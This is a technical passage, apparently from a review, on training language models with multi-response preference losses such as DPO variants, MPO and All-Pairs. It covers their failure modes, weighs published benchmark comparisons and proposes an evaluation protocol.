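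Ranking accuracy on held-out data does not show when a model's answers are getting worse. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked responses best tended to write the worst answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and a reward model's preference for their text. Generating a few dozen answers at every checkpoint is a better check. Multiplying the average shift in the hidden state by the output matrix can reveal the problem even earlier. In seven of nine runs, the token that later dominated the output was already among the eight this shift raised most.

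Li and colleagues recommend penalising the shift directly. In their longest Llama-2 runs, the NLL term alone still left 71% of the lost probability on one token, but only 2% of samples degenerated, compared with 6–12% with the penalty. The NLL term, the simpler safeguard, therefore looks sufficient unless training runs long. Raising β also limits the push but can lower performance. In Leng and colleagues' experiments with the NLL term, All-Pairs ended at 52.0 with β = 2 and at 44.8 with β = 15.

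### Good responses in the rejected set

In the worked example, C is chosen and D rejected although their rewards differ by only 0.1. If the two texts are also similar, the group loss can push C down. To first order, one step changes the log-probability of response i in proportion to

−Σⱼ cⱼ · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where cⱼ is the coefficient of response j. Suppose all six gradients have length 1, those of C and D have an inner product of 0.95, and the rest are unrelated.

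| Loss | Change in C | Change in D |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on C and D alone | +0.031 | −0.031 |
| Margin | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| All-Pairs | −0.005 | −0.022 |
| Softmax | −0.075 | −0.105 |
| MPO | −0.101 | −0.117 |

When DPO trains on C and D alone, their gradients nearly cancel and the step changes the model little. In a group, D is also ranked below A and B, so its coefficient is larger than C's, and lowering D's probability lowers C's too. Softmax and MPO do the most harm here because they concentrate on high-scoring rejected responses, which is an advantage in other cases.

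Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed this in GRPO with eight answers per mathematics problem. They made one update on one problem at a time and measured how much the likelihood of the correct answers changed. Some gained almost nothing and others became less likely. The smallest gains came on problems whose wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Ignoring the wrong answers usually made the likelihood of the correct ones rise much more, but a model trained entirely that way scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Rejected responses are useful on the whole, so it makes sense to remove only the doubtful ones. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), wrong answers also do more damage when the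 model already assigns them low probability.

Averages over all prompts barely show this failure. A developer can group prompts by the difference in reward between the worst chosen and the best rejected response, and plot the scores of the chosen responses for each group. If these scores fall mainly in the groups where the difference is small, the split into chosen and rejected responses is probably the cause.

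The first remedy is to leave a gap between the sets, which here means dropping both C and D. D's implicit score then stays too high, but that matters less if D is about as good as C. The NLL term is a poor substitute because, with the −0.167 from above, All-Pairs would raise D by 0.136 as well as C by 0.162. When near-misses are actually wrong, as in mathematics, dropping them loses information. For that case, Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on wrong answers only for the tokens that most lower the probability of correct answers. They report consistent gains on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

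### One chosen response that carries the whole set

The earlier example with B's score at 5 showed that one chosen response can make MPO's loss small by itself. The formula shows how far the others can then fall. Write S for the sum of exp(u) over the chosen responses and R for the sum over the rejected ones. The loss is

L = log(1 + R/S) ≤ log(1 + R · exp(−u_max))

where u_max is the highest score in the chosen set. The bound holds whatever the other chosen responses do. In the worked example R is 3.04. If B's score rose to 4.1 while those of A and C fell to −5, the loss would drop from 0.59 to 0.05, even though the best response in the pool had become far less likely than under the reference model. All-Pairs would have a loss of 3.3 on the same scores.

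Gupta and colleagues prove that MPO drives the probability of rejected responses towards zero, but their proof does not limit how the remaining probability is divided among the chosen responses. Nearly all of it could go to a few of them. It is uncertain whether this happens in real training runs. MPO's benchmark scores are close to those of All-Pairs, but most of those benchmarks reward a single correct answer and would not reveal a loss of variety.

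A developer can detect concentration by logging the lowest implicit score in each chosen set alongside the average. They can also log the effective number of chosen responses, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of S. This number starts at 2.8 in the example and falls to 1.0 in the scenario above. To prevent concentration, a developer can add the NLL term to MPO or switch to All-Pairs or Softmax.

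### Overfitting to repeated prompts

Three preferred and three rejected responses to a prompt form nine pairs, which can make a dataset look nine times larger than it is. This caused the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model mentioned earlier. OpenAI first shuffled all pairs together, so each of a prompt's nine ranked responses could appear in eight updates, and the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping a prompt's pairs in the same update prevented this, and the model had to process each response only once.

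A group loss provides this protection automatically, as long as the whole group enters a single update. Splitting groups into pairs and shuffling the pairs removes the protection, and so does training for many epochs.

In a more recent example, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The original text was the chosen response, and the model's own attempts were the rejected ones. With one pair for each of 65 prompts, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 0.28 points of chrF, a measure of character overlap with the original. With five rejected responses per prompt (325 pairs), DPO never improved on its starting point.

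This evidence is weak because the test set had 12 poems and scores varied by about 0.28 points between random seeds, as much as the gain. The larger dataset also meant about five times as many updates per epoch, all using the same 65 chosen texts, so the result may reflect too much training rather than too many responses. Feng and Yang have firmer evidence for variety from supervised training on another task, where two epochs on 283,000 examples beat ten epochs on a tenth of those examples in about the same time.

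Overfitting shows up as a gap between chosen and rejected scores that keeps growing on training prompts but not on new ones. To detect it, developers must hold out whole prompts. If pairs from one prompt appear in both the training and validation sets, the validation curve will look better than it should because the model has already trained on that prompt. The first remedy is to train for fewer epochs, and the next is to use more prompts with fewer responses each.

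### Errors that all the scores share

Adding responses reduces random error but not systematic error, as in the earlier example of answers that were 80 tokens too long. A systematic error that adds the same amount to every reward is harmless, because it changes neither the order of the responses nor the differences between their rewards. It does harm when it depends on a feature of the response, such as length, formatting or a confident tone.

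A larger group can make the policy learn a bias in the rewards faster. Suppose the rewards have a correlation of 0.3 with length that has nothing to do with quality, and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If the developer samples 16 responses per prompt and splits them in half by reward, the chosen responses will be about 46 tokens longer on average than the rejected ones. For one random pair from the two halves, the difference in length has a standard deviation of about 137 tokens across prompts, so the bias is hard to see in the noise. For the averages of eight against eight, the standard deviation is only about 49. The average bias is the same, but the chosen side is longer on a larger share of prompts, so training pushes the policy toward longer responses more consistently.

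Length normalisation stops the loss from favouring responses for having many tokens, but the policy still learns to write more if the chosen responses are longer because the scorer gives long answers higher scores. Comparing the average length of the chosen and rejected responses before training can reveal this bias. The same comparison can be made for other features the scorer might favour, such as lists and headings. During training, logging the length of newly generated answers shows whether they are getting longer.

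If the sets differ, a developer can choose pairs or groups so that their average lengths match, or subtract the part of the reward that length predicts. Both methods also remove some real differences in quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. The best check for biases that nobody thought to measure is to have people or an unrelated reward model judge a few hundred of the comparisons.

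### From symptom to remedy

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen scores fall while the gap to rejected ones grows | Likelihood displacement | Add the NLL term with α = 1 |
| Ranking accuracy stays high, but generated text gets worse or repeats | The loss pushes too far | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then raise β |
| Chosen scores fall mainly on prompts with close rewards | Good responses in the rejected set | Leave a gap between the sets |
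| Loss is low, but the lowest chosen score keeps falling | One response carries the set | Replace MPO with All-Pairs or Softmax |
| The gap grows on training prompts but not on held-out ones | Overfitting to repeated prompts | Keep each group in one update and train for fewer epochs |
| Answers grow longer, and chosen responses are longer than rejected ones | A bias in the scorer | Match lengths between the sets |

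## How to judge whether several responses beat one pair

Even if a stable group run scores higher than DPO, the extra responses may not be the reason, because the two runs usually differ in other ways too. Many of the gains described above came with a different scorer, a differently tuned loss or a poorly chosen pair. Leng and colleagues removed several of these differences in the most careful comparison so far.

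### Groups against one random pair

The experiments started from three fine-tuned models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Olmo 3.1 (32 billion). Sixteen other models, ranging from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, generated the responses, which were ranked by their scores from a Skywork reward model. The groups came from the top and bottom of this ranking and had 16 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and eight for the largest. Every run included the NLL term and made one pass through the same prompts in 1,139 updates.

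The DPO baseline drew one response at random from each set. A second baseline imitated the chosen responses and ignored the rejected ones. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. (The 4B averages leave out two mathematics competitions that were too hard for that model.)

| Training | 4B | 7B | 32B | 32B, mathematics | 32B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 | 39.0 | 52.9 |
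| Chosen responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.3 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that "group-wise variants consistently outperform single-pair DPO". The averages support this for the two larger models but not for the smallest, where Softmax tied with DPO and the other three losses did worse.

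At 32B, almost all of the gain is in mathematics, where the group losses beat DPO by 4.9 to 7.0 points. On the other nine benchmarks, only All-Pairs beat DPO, by half a point, and the other group losses were 0.7 to 1.7 points behind. At 7B, three of the four losses also gained 1.5 to 2.0 points outside mathematics. The case for groups is therefore much stronger for a developer who wants a better mathematics model than for one who wants a better general assistant.

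In the online mathematics experiments, the group losses also beat DPO trained on one random pair per prompt, averaging 46.6 to 47.6 against DPO's 45.7 when all used the NLL term.

Neither setting gives much reason to prefer one group loss over another. The losses' averages were within 1.1 points of one another at 7B and 2.1 points at 32B. All-Pairs had the highest average for both of these models but the lowest for the 4B model.

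### Groups against the best-versus-worst pair

A random pair is a weak baseline because its chosen response is often mediocre, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most in DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that read images, pairs with the largest difference in reward gave a better average than random pairs.

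Leng and colleagues also trained DPO on the best-versus-worst pair, but only with β = 2, so the table uses β = 2 for every method.

| Model | Random pair | Best-versus-worst pair | Margin | MPO | All-Pairs | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 29.6 |
| 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 |

The group losses beat the random pair in nine of the 12 comparisons, but they beat the best-versus-worst pair in only six, with one tie. All-Pairs still leads that pair by 1.5 points at 7B and 1.2 at 32B, while Margin trails it at both sizes.

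Training on the best-versus-worst pair also produced most of the mathematics gain at 32B. It scored 59.4 in mathematics, nearly the same as All-Pairs, while using two responses per prompt instead of eight. All-Pairs' remaining lead comes from the other benchmarks, where it scored 59.5, compared with 57.7 for the single pair.

The results support All-Pairs over a well-separated pair by a little more than a point for the two larger models, but they don't support group losses in general. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap narrows, but they go too far in writing that their conclusion does not change.

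### How much each doubling adds

The 7B model was also trained on smaller groups, using the β that had worked best for each loss with 16 responses. The first row shows the DPO runs with the same β.

| Responses per prompt | Margin, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-Pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (random-pair DPO) | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
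| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

On average, going from two responses per prompt to four added 2.4 points, going to eight added another 2.0, and going to 16 added only 0.4. Each step also doubled the number of responses in training.

About a third of Margin's 4.4-point gain between four and eight responses comes from one benchmark, BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which its score rose from 50 to 72. Several other runs on this model also scored either near 50 or above 70 on BBH, with few in between. A change in how the model formats its answers could produce this pattern, so a developer should read some of the answers before attributing the gain to better reasoning.

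Leng and colleagues do not say how they picked the responses for the smaller groups. If they took the top two and bottom two by reward, the best-versus-worst pair, at 50.5, would be a better baseline for All-Pairs. Four responses would then add only 0.1 points, and 16 would add 1.5.

### What else differed between the runs

All the runs used the same prompts and the same number of updates, but the model saw eight times as many responses per prompt with groups of 16 as with pairs. The NLL term also trained it to imitate eight chosen responses per prompt instead of one. Imitation alone can't explain the gain, because training on chosen responses without rejected ones scored well below DPO. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of combining responses in one loss from the benefit of processing more text.

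One additional run would separate the effect of training on more responses per update from the effect of comparing every chosen response with every rejected one. In the worked example, the developer could form three disjoint pairs, such as A with D, B with E and C with F, and average their DPO losses in one update. This uses every response once. Averaging over the six possible ways to form the pairs gives exactly the same coefficients as All-Pairs. If this run scored as well as All-Pairs, the gain would come from the extra responses, and the extra comparisons would add nothing.

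Tuning was more even. For the 4B and 7B models, DPO and the group losses were each tried with four values of β. At the last checkpoint of the 7B model, group losses beat random-pair DPO with the same β in 15 of 16 comparisons, so their lead doesn't depend on a single value of β. Still, raising β from 2 to 15 lowered DPO from 48.3 to 43.0 and raised Margin from 47.8 to 50.7. At 32B, every method used β = 2, which was Margin's worst value at 7B. DPO did best at the lowest value tested, so a lower β might have helped it. All methods also shared one learning rate, which may not suit a noisy pair gradient and a smoother group gradient equally well.

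The choice of checkpoint is another source of error. Leng and colleagues measured mathematics scores every 100 steps, then compared the best checkpoint by that measure with the last one and reported the better of the two. They applied the same rule to every method, but it gives an advantage to mathematics and to runs that peak early. Softmax's 32.8 at 4B, which tied with DPO, comes from step 200, and the same run ended at 28.2. Using only the last checkpoints, DPO would score higher than all four group losses at 4B, even with the best β for each.

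They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, but their checkpoints give a rough idea of the noise. During the last 39 steps of the 7B DPO run, when the learning rate had almost reached zero, the score rose from 81.0 to 85.2 on MATH500 and fell from 25.2 to 21.3 on AIME25. The overall average moved by only 0.2 because such swings largely cancel. A three-point lead in the average at 7B is therefore probably real, but the differences among the group losses could easily be noise.

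The evaluation uses mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programs and instructions that a rule can check, so its results do not depend on a judge that shares the reward model's biases. Experiments on UltraFeedback are more exposed to that risk. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained on responses scored by GPT-4 and used GPT-4 Turbo as the MT-Bench judge. Their best group scheme beat SimPO, which uses one pair, by 0.19 points on MT-Bench but lost to it on Arena-Hard, 21.6% to 23.4%. Checkable benchmarks, however, barely measure the helpfulness or clarity of open-ended answers, which much preference data is about.

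### Repeated runs on mathematics and code

The GraphDPO scores reported earlier are averages over several seeds, and Liu, Sun and colleagues also report the spread between runs. All the losses, including DPO on the best-versus-worst pair, had pools of the same size. The table shows each loss's lead over DPO in points. Brackets show the standard deviation that seeds alone would produce in the difference between two single runs.

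| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce (PRO) | +1.8 (0.8) | −0.4 (1.9) | +0.5 (1.1) |
| LiPO | +2.6 (1.0) | +2.7 (0.5) | +0.6 (1.2) |
| MPO | +2.9 (0.9) | +1.8 (0.6) | −0.6 (1.3) |
| SWEPO, a weighted group loss | +4.2 (0.8) | +2.3 (0.9) | −1.0 (1.8) |
| GraphDPO | +5.4 (0.8) | +4.7 (0.5) | +4.6 (1.3) |

On the two mathematics tests, most losses that use all eight responses beat the pair by more than the noise. On APPS, the programming test, the four older losses show no effect. Only GraphDPO does, but it is the method the paper introduces. Its β ranged from 0.002 to 0.5 across the three tests, and the paper describes no comparable search for the baselines.

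In a further experiment on GSM8K, a detail of the setup could be mistaken for a benefit of larger groups. With two responses per prompt, PRO and GraphDPO are both ordinary DPO, except that GraphDPO skips ties, where both answers are right or both are wrong, while PRO orders them arbitrarily. The untrained model solved 81% of the test problems, and at that success rate at least 69% of pairs would be ties. With two responses, PRO scored 86.7% and GraphDPO 88.8%, so they differed by about two points even without larger groups.

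GraphDPO then rose to 92.0% with four responses and 92.4% with eight. This agrees with the levelling-off that Leng and colleagues found, although each figure comes from a single run. Part of the rise occurs because a larger set of responses is more likely to include both a right and a wrong answer. If every problem were equally hard, two responses would include both on 31% of problems, while eight would do so on 82%. A single pair chosen from a pool of eight would have the same advantage, so the experiment doesn't show that using all eight in the loss is necessary.

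### A case where all pairs did worse

Outside language modelling, *UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of forming pairs for a neural network that plans delivery routes. The route must be as short as possible while reaching each of 50 stops within a set time window. The network samples 50 routes per problem. Valid routes are ranked first, by length, followed by invalid ones, by a combination of length and lateness.

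The table shows results on 10,000 test problems at each of two difficulty levels. "Unsolved" is the share of problems for which the network found no valid route, and "excess" is how much longer its routes were, on average, than a conventional solver's.

| Pairs used in training | Medium, unsolved | Medium, excess | Hard, unsolved | Hard, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route against each other route | 0.08% | 1.86% | 1.32% | 0.55% |
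| Best against worst | 0.08% | 3.08% | 1.09% | 0.60% |
| All pairs | 2.08% | 3.14% | 7.67% | 0.07% |
| Each other route against the worst | 4.92% | 4.22% | 27.25% | 2.07% |

Using all pairs left 767 hard problems unsolved, compared with 109 for the single best-versus-worst pair. The all-pairs method had the shortest average route on the hard problems, but that average excludes unsolved problems, so a method can look better because it fails on the most difficult ones.

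Fang and colleagues blame misleading gradients from the many extra pairs. A short calculation supports this explanation. When 50 ranked routes have equal scores, a plain all-pairs loss pushes up every route in the top half, and the best one receives only 8% of the upward push. A routing problem usually has one best route, so raising the twentieth-best does little good. Raising several responses makes more sense for open-ended prompts, which often have many good answers.

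The all-pairs loss in this experiment also differs from the one that Leng and colleagues tested, because it includes pairs of two valid routes and pairs of two invalid routes. Fang and colleagues tried pairing valid routes only with invalid ones, which is closer to All-Pairs on a chosen and a rejected set. They report that this worked worse in preliminary experiments but give no figures.

It is harder to say whether comparing the best route with every other route beats using a single pair. The single pair left slightly fewer hard problems unsolved, while the larger scheme appears to find much shorter routes on medium problems, with a difference of 1.2 points in excess length. That difference is unreliable because all three of the paper's figures for the single pair on medium problems, including route length, are identical to those it gives elsewhere for the larger scheme without test-time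 augmentation (trying mirrored and rotated copies of each problem). Either someone copied the wrong row or the two schemes were tested under different conditions.

In a cleaner comparison, training on only every fourth route in the ranked list raised the share of unsolved hard problems from 1.32% to 1.75%. Using more routes therefore helped modestly, as long as the best one was the chosen response in every pair.

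### A test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems by building one pool of scored responses and training every method on it. The first five runs below use the same prompts and the same number of updates. The sixth gets the same total compute as the group loss.

| Run | Responses scored per prompt | Responses trained on per prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses only | 16 | 8 | Whether rejected responses help |
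| One random pair | 16 | 2 | The usual weak baseline |
| One well-chosen pair | 16 | 2 | Whether choosing the pair carefully is enough |
| Eight disjoint pairs in one update | 16 | 16 | Whether training on more responses is enough |
| Group loss | 16 | 16 | Whether combining responses adds anything |
| Best against worst of five | 5 | 2 | Whether more prompts would be a better use of the budget |

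The last run matters most in practice. By the earlier estimate, generating, scoring and training on 16 responses takes as much computation as 272 forward passes. Sampling five responses and training on one pair takes 65, so the same computation covers about four times as many prompts. The developer can keep the number of updates equal by increasing the batch size in proportion. If the pool of responses already exists, DPO could train on one pair from each of almost ten prompts with the computation used for one group of 16.

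The rest of the protocol concerns tuning and measurement:

1. Set aside validation prompts that cover every task of interest, and keep them separate from the final tests.
2. Give each method the same number of trials for β and the learning rate. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.
3. Choose checkpoints on the validation prompts, and report the last checkpoint as well.
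4. Record the number of responses sampled and trained on, the updates and the GPU hours, along with the warning signs from the previous section.
5. Report scores by type of task, because an average can hide a gain in mathematics and a loss elsewhere.
6. For open-ended answers, use a judge from a different model family than the reward model, and report answer length next to the win rate.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) uses the same swapped-order check as Cao and colleagues, but counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. The judge must also stay the same throughout the comparison. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, warns that scores from its DPO experiments are comparable only within a table, because the judges and test versions changed between experiments.

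The number of repeated runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.8 points, as it was for DPO on GSM8K in the GraphDPO experiments. With three runs per method, the difference between two averages must exceed about 1.8 points before a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With five runs, the threshold is 1.2 points, and detecting a difference of half a point takes about 21 runs per method. Most developers can't do that many, so it makes sense to decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra computation and choose the number of runs accordingly.

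Running more seeds doesn't measure the noise that comes from the choice of test questions. On a test of 500 problems with 85% accuracy, a different sample of problems would shift the score by about 1.6 points. Comparing two models problem by problem on the same test removes much of this noise, because many of the same problems are easy or hard for both.
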